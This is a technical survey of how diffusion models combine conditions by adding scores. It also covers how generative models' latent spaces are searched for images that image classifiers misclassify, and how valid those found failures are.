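Taking logarithms turns multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so the scores combine in the same way:

S(x) = S₁(x) + S₂(x) − S₀(x).

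A program can therefore run a diffusion model once under each of the three conditions at every sampling step, combine the three scores and use the combined score to update the sample. The prior over latent codes stays the same, but the combined score defines a new generator G.

Dividing by P₀ makes the new combination possible. The simple product P₁ · P₂ is zero wherever either distribution is zero, so it can't produce a picture that one of them excludes. Suppose that each distribution gives a tiny density ε to each object that should not be there. A picture with both objects then has a density of about ε under P₁, ε under P₂ and ε² under P₀, so the ratio P₁ · P₂/P₀ is about ε · ε/ε² = 1, however small ε is. If the base P₀ instead consists of pictures with one object, either a couch or a painting, a picture with both has a density of about ε under P₀, so the ratio is only about ε and the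 combination practically disappears.

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, showed this effect with CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. They added the scores for single objects at up to nine positions. With empty scenes as the base, the method correctly placed several objects, but the results deteriorated as more were added. When the base scenes had one object at a random position, the method often produced no objects. A similar base worked better when the training scenes contained up to five objects, probably because the other objects were then nearly independent of the chosen one.

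### Factorised conditionals

Bradley and colleagues proved that adding exact scores samples correctly from the combined distribution in an ideal case they call factorised conditionals. In this case, each condition changes its own set of pixel values and leaves the others as they are in the base distribution, and the sets are independent. Noise affects each pixel value separately, so it does not mix the sets, and the sum of scores is correct at every noise level.

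The sets can differ by colour channel rather than by region of the picture. Yellow objects in CLEVR differ from the grey background mainly in the blue channel, whereas blue, cyan and magenta objects have nearly the same blue values as the background. Yellow combined successfully with these three colours but not with brown, grey, green or red.

Properties such as artistic style affect every pixel. The formula for P(x) still holds if the conditions are factorised in other coordinates, such as one group of features for style and another for content, even if those features are unknown. But the sampler adds noise to pixels rather than features, so the sum of scores may be wrong at intermediate noise levels. Bradley and colleagues proved that sampling still works if the change of coordinates is a rotation, but they have no guarantee for other changes. In their example pictures, "photo of a dog"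 combined well with "photo, with red hat" but not with "photo of a horse", because both animal prompts determine the subject.

The formula also covers some cases where the elements are not independent. Soiffer and colleagues describe a system in which a downstream part depends on an upstream part. If one intervention changes only the upstream part, and another changes only how the downstream part responds to it, the formula gives the distribution when both are applied together. This is useful in biology, where a laboratory may have data on single drugs but not on every pair.

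### Two sources of error

Soiffer and colleagues argue that standard diffusion models often cannot use the formula even when it is correct. They distinguish two errors. One, which they call inference-time approximation error, comes from the sampling method and remains even if the model has learned every score perfectly. The sum S₁ + S₂ − S₀ is correct for clean images and for pure noise, but generally not at the noise levels in between, because adding noise to the distributions and then combining them gives a different result from combining them first.

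The other is the network's score estimation error. If typical images of the new combination lie where P₀, P₁ and P₂ all have low density, the sampler has to rely on scores in regions where the network had few or no training examples.

A recent method called Feynman–Kac correction reduces the sampling error. It runs K sampling runs, called particles, in parallel and gives each one a weight that accounts for the error from summing the scores. At every step, it duplicates particles with high weights and drops those with low weights, so the correction needs more than one particle.

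For two conditions, the formula for the weights simplifies. The logarithm of a particle's weight changes at a rate proportional to

(S₁ − S₀) · (S₂ − S₀),

the dot product of the changes that the two conditions make to the score. For factorised conditionals, these changes affect different pixel values, so the product is zero, all the weights stay equal, and there is nothing to correct. But learned scores contain errors, and the product is then not exactly zero. The correction consists entirely of estimation error in this case, and the program duplicates particles because of the network's mistakes.

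### The Gaussian test

Soiffer and colleagues measured both errors with Gaussian distributions of points in a plane, for which they could calculate the correct answer. All the distributions have mean zero. P₁ has covariance diag(10, 1), so it is wide horizontally and narrow vertically, and P₂ has covariance diag(1, 10). The combined covariance is

Σ = (Σ₁⁻¹ + Σ₂⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹.

If the base P₀ has covariance I, the target's inverse covariance is diag(0.1, 1) + diag(1, 0.1) − diag(1, 1) = diag(0.1, 0.1), so Σ = 10·I. The target is wide in both directions, although no source distribution is. About 10 percent of its points have both coordinates larger than √10 in absolute value, compared with about 5 in 10,000 points from P₁ or P₂ and almost none from P₀. If the base has covariance 10·I instead, the target has covariance I and lies where all three sources have plenty of points.

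With a base of I or 10·I, the conditionals factorise because P₁ and P₂ each differ from the base in one coordinate. The experimenters also used bases of 1.1·I and 20·I, for which the conditionals do not factorise. For a base of 1.1·I, the correct combined variance is 5.2 in each direction, but a deterministic sampler that adds exact scores multiplies and divides the variances, giving 10/1.1 ≈ 9.1.

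The table gives the sliced Wasserstein distance between 5,000 generated points and 5,000 points from the target, averaged over 30 training runs. This measure projects both sets onto many random lines and calculates how far the points would have to move along each line to match. The learned scores come from a network trained on 10,000 samples.

| Base | Target | Learned scores, no correction | Learned scores, 256 particles | Exact scores, no correction | Exact scores, 256 particles |
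|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10·I | I, well covered | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20·I | 0.95·I, well covered | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| I | 10·I, poorly covered | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1·I | 5.2·I, poorly covered | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

With exact scores, the correction works as intended, making no difference for factorised conditionals and removing most of the error for the others. With learned scores, it helps slightly in one of the well-covered cases but greatly increases the error when the target is poorly covered. A sampler that put every point at the centre would have an error of 3.16 on the 10·I target, so an error of 2.82 is almost as bad.

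The uncorrected result for the 10·I target is less severe than it looks, because this target is √10 times as wide as the well-covered one and distances grow in proportion. Relative to the target's width, the error rises from about 0.07 to 0.12. The absolute error also falls with more training data, from 0.97 with 100 samples to 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.39 with 10,000. The paper's title calls the failure "catastrophic", but in this experiment the word fits the corrected sampler much better than the plain sum of scores.

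The correction can also help outside the data. In a test with mixtures of Gaussians, where the combination fell between the peaks of its sources, the distance dropped from 3.96 without correction to 2.17 with 16 particles, then rose to 2.67 with 256. With exact scores instead of the network's, the distance kept falling, to 1.47. A few particles removed more sampling error than they added, but further particles mostly amplified the network's mistakes.

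Using one network for all the conditions also helped. When Soiffer and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three distributions, the uncorrected error for the 10·I target rose from 0.39 to 0.76. The separate networks had learned their own distributions equally well, so learning each element accurately does not guarantee an accurate combination.

From these results, they conjecture that in some well-motivated settings, changing only the sampling method cannot make a standard model combine conditions efficiently. The experiments support this for one correction method but do not rule out that others could work.

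### Couches, paintings and coffee tables

The same paper tested the method on pictures of rooms generated by a text-to-image model. A couch and a framed painting are approximately factorised because they usually occupy different parts of a picture, but a couch and a coffee table are less so because they need the same floor space.

In the well-covered setting, the base pictures were split equally among an empty room, only a couch, only a second object (a painting or a coffee table), and both objects. Nearly all pictures in the first condition contained a couch, and half of those also contained the second object. Nearly all pictures in the second condition contained the second object, and half of those also contained a couch. By the formula, 96 percent of the target distribution shows both objects. Adding scores usually produced both a couch and a painting but sometimes omitted one, and using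 16 particles fixed this. For the couch and coffee table, the uncorrected sampler often failed to draw both and distorted the objects, while 16 particles produced pictures with both.

In the poorly covered setting, 95 percent of the base pictures were empty rooms, and the other three kinds made up 1.7 percent each. In the two conditions, 95 percent of the pictures instead showed only a couch or only the other object, and the other three kinds again made up 1.7 percent each. Couches and paintings now appeared together only occasionally, and using more particles made the pictures more distorted. Couches and coffee tables never appeared together, and the pictures were severely distorted.

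Under Soiffer and colleagues' own formula, less than 1 percent of the target shows both objects. Pictures with both have a weight of 0.017 × 0.017/0.017 = 0.017, while pictures with only a couch have a weight of 0.95 × 0.017/0.017 = 0.95, as do pictures with only the other object. A perfect sampler would therefore almost always draw one object alone. Soiffer and colleagues treat the missing combinations as failures because they expect nearly all of the target to show both objects.

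The base causes this problem, as it did in CLEVR. Each object appears in 3.3 percent of the base pictures, and both appear together in 1.7 percent. If the objects were independent, only 0.11 percent would show both. If they were also independent in both conditions, with each object as frequent as before, about 93 percent of the target would show both. The missing combinations are therefore not evidence that the model failed to combine what it had learned, though the distorted pictures are still evidence of score estimation error. The evidence is also limited to example pictures, with no count of successes.

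### Adding images instead of scores

Other researchers have built the structure of the combination into the model itself. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied generators that compute one image for each object and add them up:

G(z) = G₁(z₁) + G₂(z₂).

They trained an autoencoder of this kind on pictures of two balls at different heights but left out every picture in which both balls were in the upper half. The model still produced such pictures. The reason is a simple identity for additive generators:

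G(high, high) = G(high, low) + G(low, high) − G(low, low).

All three pictures on the right are of kinds found in the training data. The identity has the same form as the sum of scores, but with images in place of scores. The weights sum to 1, so the new picture lies in the affine hull of the others and would count as extrapolation, not hyperpolation, under Ord's flat definition.

Finding latent coordinates that each control one ball is harder, because the training pictures have no labels. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that an additive model that reconstructs its training data perfectly must learn such coordinates if the range of training positions is connected and the images vary with position in a sufficiently nonlinear way. On the unseen pictures, the rank correlation between the learned coordinates and the true heights was about 0.90 for the additive model and 0.74 for an ordinary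 one.

Here a code from an unused part of the latent space provably gives a sensible image outside the support of the training distribution, because the generator is additive: it forms the image by summing a separate image for each ball. Separate coordinates for the two balls would not be enough, because an ordinary generator could produce anything for pairs of heights that never occurred in training. Additivity fails when one ball passes in front of the other, since the image is then no longer the sum of two images, so the result does not carry over directly to photographs.

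### Training for independence

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, kept the ordinary diffusion network but changed its training. They added a penalty on

‖S₁₂ − S₁ − S₂ + S₀‖²,

where S₁₂ is the model's score for two properties together. The penalty is zero when adding scores gives the same result as requesting both properties at once.

One test used coloured MNIST digits, with only some pairs of digit and colour appearing in training. A classifier then checked whether pictures of the unseen pairs had the right digit and the right colour. A standard model succeeded in 33 percent of cases when it received the pair directly, but in only 7 percent when the separate scores for digit and colour were added. If the digit 4 appears in only a few colours during training, the score for "4" also pulls the picture towards those colours, which conflicts with the score for a new colour. The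 penalty raised the success rate for added scores from 7 to 52 percent. On Shapes3D, a set of simple scenes with six labelled properties, the rate rose from 52 to 91 percent.

The gain depends on the assumption that the properties are independent once the image is known, which the penalty trains the network to satisfy. Every value of each property must also appear somewhere in the training data. Sethi and colleagues had already shown experimentally that training on a broader range of combinations helps, and the penalty partly makes up for the missing ones.

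Results were much worse on real photographs. Gaudi and colleagues trained models on CelebA faces that included no smiling men, then requested a smiling man. When the two properties were combined by adding scores, the classifier accepted 8.8 percent of the pictures from the model with the penalty, 10.6 percent from the standard model and 24.2 percent from a method with a separate model for each property. The penalty made the faces more realistic but did not solve the problem of combining the two properties.

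### One model that counts beyond its training data

A single diffusion model can sometimes learn to combine objects without adding scores. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects, then requested scenes with more, giving the desired positions as input. The results depended on the input's format. A model that received a grid marking every object's position could draw up to seven objects. One that received the same positions as a list in random order could draw only three, and one whose grid marked a single object during training could draw two.

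Bradley attributes the difference to a form of locality that extends the idea behind patch mosaics from pixels to conditions. In the successful model, the score at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby requested positions. The network can therefore process each part of the picture in much the same way whether the whole scene has three objects or seven. In the failing models, distant requested positions also affected the score.

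To test this explanation, Bradley changed the architecture of the two failing models to enforce locality. With the same training data, both could then draw up to nine objects. This is strong evidence that the original models failed because they lacked locality. However, a model counts as reaching nine if it sometimes succeeds at every number up to nine, so the figure is an upper limit and doesn't measure reliability.

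It is unclear whether large text-to-image models separate concepts in this way. In Stable Diffusion XL, Bradley found that each word of a prompt affected different parts of the picture almost equally, even when the prompt gave each of three animals its own position. The model rarely placed all three correctly. Bradley then tested whether concepts were separate in the network's internal features. If they were, unrelated concepts would change those features in perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of zero. Bradley found only partial separation, with a similarity of 0.27 to 0.33 between concepts from different categories, such as animals and art styles, and 0.41 to 0.47 between concepts in the same category.

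### Structural extrapolation

*Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general framework, SEDGE. They distinguish the features of an image from the specifications it satisfies, and assume that the features determine the specifications. In their example, a peacock eating ice cream, the specifications "peacock" and "eating ice cream" both depend on one feature, the beak.

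If two specifications share no features, Zhang and colleagues proved that the training data determine the distribution of images that satisfy both. If they do share features, the training data do not determine it. For a shared feature X, the formula contains the factor

P(X | first specification) · P(X | second specification) / P(X),

which has the same form as composition by adding scores. But P(X) refers to all possible images, including combinations that the training data leave out. The paper proposes to treat the missing combinations as rare and to use the training distribution instead. This can still cause large errors, because the formula divides by P(X), and a small change in a very low density can change the ratio a great deal.

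A weaker result requires only that some value of the shared feature occur with each specification separately. In that case, at least one image that satisfies both can be constructed. In the peacock example, the shared value is a beak that could belong to a peacock and could also be eating ice cream.

This method also relies mainly on the assumption of conditional independence. Once the features are known, whether an image satisfies one specification gives no further information about whether it satisfies the other, so a program can check each specification separately. In a synthetic test, removing this assumption raised the error from 0.047 to 0.069, while removing the assumption that each specification depends on few features left the error unchanged.

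The evidence for images is much weaker. On 75 prompts with new combinations, GPT-4o gave SEDGE an average alignment score of 53.0 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for SANA, the image model SEDGE is built on, and 50.0 percent for Aligner, an earlier method that also uses separate concepts. SEDGE's lead over SANA is 1.1 percentage points, less than the 1.3 points that a single prompt can contribute to the average.

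## Searching latent space for inputs on which a classifier fails

Engineers usually measure an image classifier's accuracy on a test set of labelled images that it did not train on. These images often come from the same source as the training images, so both sets may lack the same conditions, such as unusual handwriting or snow. A generative model can produce more images, and a program can search the model's latent space for ones that the classifier gets wrong. This method, called latent-space test generation, is the main practical use of exploring a latent space for unfamiliar images.

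A program could also search pixel values directly, but many of the pictures it found would be useless for testing. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) compared pixel search with a search through a VAE's latent space, using handwritten digits. Both searches started from a random point and looked for a picture whose effect on the classifier's neurons differed by a set amount from that of the training pictures. The pixel search produced something like static, while the latent search produced something like a digit. A pixel search that starts from a real photograph can change the classifier's answer with noise too faint to see. Such noise matters if someone attacks the classifier, but cameras rarely produce it.

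### The search step by step

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them:

1. Choose a starting code whose image has a known label, and check that the classifier gives this label.
2. Make 25 copies of the code and add random noise to each, z′ = z + δε, where ε is a standard Gaussian sample and δ sets the size of the step.
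3. Generate an image from each code and compute the score F = (confidence in the expected label) − (highest confidence in any other label). If a score is negative, the classifier has changed its answer, so stop and return that image.
4. Otherwise, keep the ten codes with the lowest scores. Double δ if the best score did not improve in this round, or reset it if it did. Make 15 new codes by joining the first part of one kept code to the last part of another and adding noise.
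5. Limit every coordinate of the new codes to the range that occurred during the generator's training. Go back to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.
6. Show the returned image to people, who decide whether it is a valid picture for the task and what its label is.

Suppose the starting code gives a clear handwritten 5, and the classifier's confidence is 0.96 for 5 and 0.03 for 3, so F = 0.93. One of the altered codes makes the vertical stroke of the 5 slightly paler. The confidences become 0.80 and 0.18, so F falls to 0.62 and the program keeps this code. Some rounds later, an even paler stroke gives 0.46 for 5 and 0.51 for 3, so F = −0.05 and the search stops. The classifier has failed if people still read the digit as a 5, but it is right if they now read it as a 3.

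The confidences in this example are invented, but *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) reports a similar real case. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 caused LeNet, an early convolutional network, to classify it as a 3.

The limit in step 5 is a weak check. In 1,000 codes of 100 Gaussian coordinates each, the values range from about −4.3 to 4.3. A code with 4 in every coordinate is within that range but is four times as long as a typical code. Maryam and colleagues nevertheless found the limit essential for keeping images valid. One likely reason is that δ can grow very fast, reaching 1,024 times its starting value after ten rounds without improvement.

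### How the method developed

Zhao and colleagues trained a GAN together with a second network, the inverter I, which estimates the code of a given image. For an image x and a classifier f, they looked for

z* = the z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

Their program drew thousands of random codes around I(x) and widened the range until the classifier changed its answer. A simple classifier with 90 percent accuracy on MNIST often failed after smaller changes than LeNet, which had 99 percent accuracy, so the size of the change gives a rough measure of robustness.

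The formula does not require the image to keep its true label. In a test with photographs of churches and towers, some changes sharpened a roof or turned a tree into a tower. If the changed image contains a tower, the classifier may well be right to label it "tower".

Kang and colleagues replaced the GAN with a VAE and searched with a genetic algorithm. One search produced a digit that could be either a 4 or a 9. They also found that the search can be useful even if some of its images aren't real failures. They swapped some labels of 0s and 1s in a classifier's training data, then measured how often the search could alter one digit so that the classifier labelled it as the other. This rate rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, whereas the ordinary test set revealed the problem only when many labels were wrong. Other work from the same period is called manifold-based test generation.

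Despite its similar name, latent adversarial training changes the hidden activations of the tested network rather than a generative model's latent vector. During training, a program alters these activations to make the network's output as bad as possible, and the network learns to give the right output anyway. The aim is to prepare it for failures whose inputs nobody has found. However, the altered activations may not correspond to any input. Suppose a hidden layer turns a single number x into the pair (x, x²). The program can set the pair to (1, −1), but no real x has a negative square. A failure caused by altered activations reveals a weakness in the later layers, but it doesn't show that any image would trigger that failure. Latent-space test generation always produces an image that people can inspect.

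### Two ways a failure can be false

When the classifier's answer changes, it has failed only if the new image is valid and still has its original label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A digit that has turned into a shapeless blob is invalid, so the classifier's answer for it means little. If a 5 has turned into a clear 6, the image is valid but its label has changed, and the classifier is correct to answer "6".

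Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators and asked 220 people to label the results. They ran SINVAD on images of the digit 5 from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Excluding images on which the two assessors disagreed, 90 percent of the results were valid, but only 9 percent of the valid ones were still 5s. On MNIST, all of SINVAD's images were valid and 58 percent kept their label. Realistic images are therefore not enough, because a generator can turn one digit into a realistic image of another.

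The objective encourages this, because a perfect 6 makes the classifier confident in an answer other than 5, which gives a very low score F. Even a tiny step in latent space can change the label, since the image can switch abruptly between modes.

The problem gets worse as classifiers improve. Suppose a step changes the true digit in 5 percent of pictures, and the classifier misreads 1 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 pictures, the classifier gives a new answer for about 500 whose digit has changed and 95 whose digit has not, so only 16 percent of the apparent failures are real. If the classifier misread only 0.1 percent, the share would be about 2 percent.

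Checking every image by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that use a VAE trained on the classifier's training data and reject images that the VAE reconstructs badly. On average, the validators agreed with people 78 percent of the time. They accepted all of SINVAD's ImageNet pictures, including some that people described as showing no real object. But they rejected nearly all of 100 black-and-white house numbers from a program that redraws digits from their outlines, although the assessors agreed that 46 were valid. Such validators measure similarity to the training data, so they can discard the unfamiliar images that testers hope to find. They also cannot detect whether a label has changed. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines 13 image measures instead of using only one.

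### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models as test generators

Maryam and colleagues used the same search with all three kinds of generator. They tested classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and one for ImageNet, which they tested only on teddy bears and pizzas. Each generator made 100 starting images per task, and the search used those that the classifier labelled correctly. The researchers tried two starting values of δ, which move a code by about 0.1 and 1 percent of its length under a Gaussian prior. In total, 364 people judged the results, two for each image.

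The table gives the results for the larger step. The three numbers in each cell count the images for which the classifier's prediction changed, those that both assessors also judged valid, and those that also kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
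| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

Across both step sizes, the searches produced 1,819 apparent failures. About 65 percent were valid images, and only 35 percent were valid and kept their label. The true share may be somewhat higher, because images on which the assessors disagreed count as invalid here.

The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the GAN found the most real failures on the two digit tasks. The VAE struggled on ImageNet mainly because the classifier recognised few of its starting images, only 14 of 100 teddy bears. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the model family, because the models also differed in their training data. The VAEs and GANs learned only from the classifier's training set, while the diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had trained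 on a vast collection of web images before the researchers fine-tuned it for each task.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that the larger step made images less valid or changed more labels. But it did so in at least one case, the diffusion model on SVHN, where it raised the number of apparent failures from 66 to 95 but reduced the number of real ones from 15 to 4.

### Diffusion-based testing since 2025

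In the benchmark, diffusion models took one to two seconds per image, while the other models took about 0.02 seconds or less. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, a method that needs fewer images because it follows gradients instead of making random changes. For each test image, HyNeA attaches a new copy of part of the diffusion network and trains that copy. It does not change the latent code, so it searches over generators rather than latent codes. The training loss is lower when the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer and when the image stays close to the original in pixel values.

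In tests on three ImageNet classifiers, HyNeA changed the classifier's answer in every search, using an average of 17 to 25 images per search. Mimicry, a method that mixes the codes of a StyleGAN, used about 2,500 images per search and sometimes failed. People judged that the original label still applied to 79 percent of HyNeA's images, compared with 29 percent for Mimicry and 46 percent for a diffusion method that recombines latent codes. These percentages come from only 20 assessors, who often disagreed. They judged 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry, and four from the other diffusion method.

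Other recent methods steer images towards a second class, because classifiers are often uncertain between classes. *NatADiff* (2025) guides a diffusion model towards the overlap of two classes, because real photographs that classifiers get wrong often contain features of the wrong class. Classifiers that were not used to generate the images also misclassified them, and the images resembled natural errors more closely than those from ordinary classifier guidance. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, use a VAE variant with discrete codes and move an image's code towards the codes of images from other classes. These are also the directions in which the true label is most likely to change. Their main test counts every change in the classifier's answer as a fault, although they acknowledge that a changed answer is not necessarily an error.

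In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) compared two ways of restricting the codes of style-based GANs. Random truncation pulls codes towards the average, while the second method mixes two codes in proportions set by a binary search. Mixing exposed more faults, and its images were more varied and more often valid.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), the largest recent test, covers models that answer questions about images or judge whether a text matches an image. It represents each image as a 32 by 32 grid of entries from a list of 8,192 visual elements, replaces the most common elements with others, and decodes the result. It also rewrites the text. A separate AI model then judges whether these changes have altered the correct answer, before it receives the tested model's output.

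In one experiment, VLTest produced 148,314 apparent failures, of which the judge confirmed 81.7 percent. In 14.8 percent the correct answer had changed, in 2.1 percent the input was invalid or the judge gave no verdict, and in 1.4 percent the tested model's answer was right but worded differently. People agreed with 89 to 95 percent of the confirmed failures they checked, depending on the task. This is a much better rate than the benchmark's 35 percent, but the tasks are different, and VLTest discards edited images that differ too much from the original. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable but reduces some of VLTest's ability to find unfamiliar pictures.

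VLTest uses only images that the tested model still handles correctly after they are converted to codes and back, because this conversion can damage small details even without any edit. Without this control, researchers could mistake a generator's defects for the classifier's.

### What a found failure establishes

One valid image with an unchanged label is enough to prove that the classifier can fail. It doesn't show how often the classifier will fail in use, because the program chose the code for its effect instead of drawing it from the prior. We also can't learn much from the number of successful searches. With the larger step in the benchmark, at least 97 percent of searches changed the classifier's answer, whether its ordinary accuracy was 75 or 99 percent.

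A single image also doesn't show why the classifier failed. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) therefore looked for the general conditions behind failures. They used a StyleGAN2 trained on MNIST digits, half of which they had blurred and covered with noise. For each coordinate in one of the generator's intermediate spaces, they calculated how strongly it affected the classifier's confidence in the right digit. Changing the ten most influential coordinates added noise, bent the strokes, faded the digit or hid parts of it. A tester can use these results to decide, for example, to collect more training images with partly hidden digits.

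### Shared blind spots

A search that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds some, because the search may have been too weak. Maryam and colleagues used the VAE on MNIST to test the same classifier on the same 99 starting digits with two step sizes. The smaller step changed the classifier's answer for 4 of the digits, and the larger step changed it for all 99.

A more basic problem arises when the generator and the classifier learn from the same pictures. Suppose all the training photographs for a road-sign classifier come from dry days. Neither model has then learned what a snow-covered sign looks like. A search of the generator's latent space will practically never test the classifier on snow, so the classifier may pass despite this weakness. Even if some point in the latent space produces a snow-covered sign, nothing directs the search towards it, because the objective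 rewards any wrong answer and there are usually easier ones closer to where the search starts. Kang and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in 2020, noting that their VAE had learned from only a small sample of the plausible images.

A generator can also leave out things that are in its training data. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real photographs with images that four text-to-image models generated from the same captions. They used a network that breaks images into 32,000 visual concepts to measure how strongly each concept appeared in the two sets. Concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents were much weaker in the generated images, while others, such as palm trees and wooden backgrounds, were much stronger. A search with such a generator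 would test a classifier more on palm trees than on bird feeders, regardless of the classifier's weaknesses.

*RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that text-to-image models amplify biases in their training data. Its method finds rare attributes that a model represents internally but rarely generates, and can make them appear more often. This could help testers reach conditions that random latent codes almost never produce, but only if the model has learned them.

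### Generators trained on broader data

The generator and the classifier can have different training sets. If the generator was trained on far more varied images, searching its latent space can test the classifier on conditions missing from the classifier's own training data. For example, Stable Diffusion can generate snowy scenes to test a road-sign classifier trained only on images from dry days.

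The experiment by Le Coz and colleagues supports this reply on a small scale. They used their generator to test two classifiers, one trained on clean digits and the other on both clean and corrupted digits. The first classifier's accuracy fell faster as the images moved away from those that were easy to classify. A generator trained only on clean digits would probably have revealed less of this weakness, because its training images would have contained little noise or blur.

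The benchmark's CIFAR-10 results also suggest that breadth helps, as Stable Diffusion produced 37 real failures with the larger step and the GAN produced only 5. However, the two models also differ in design and size, and fine-tuning on the classifier's own data may have removed some of Stable Diffusion's variety. Breadth did not help on SVHN, where Stable Diffusion produced only 4 real failures and the GAN produced 15.

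Even a broadly trained generator cannot reliably draw some things. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw 758 things, such as animals, tools and buildings, and generated 25 images of each. For 162 of them, an AI judge recognised the requested thing in fewer than 80 percent of the images. When the researchers added a single attribute to things the model could draw, 84 percent of the combinations they tried failed this test. They link some of these failures to a lack of examples in the training data. For the newer SDXL Turbo, 72 percent of combinations failed. A classifier trained on similar web pictures may well perform poorly on the same things and combinations.

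With a text-to-image model, the tester can also name a missing condition in the prompt, such as snow, and search the latent space for variations of it. However, the tester has to think of the condition first. The generated snow may also look wrong in ways that confuse the classifier, so the tester needs to confirm any failure with real photographs of snow-covered signs.
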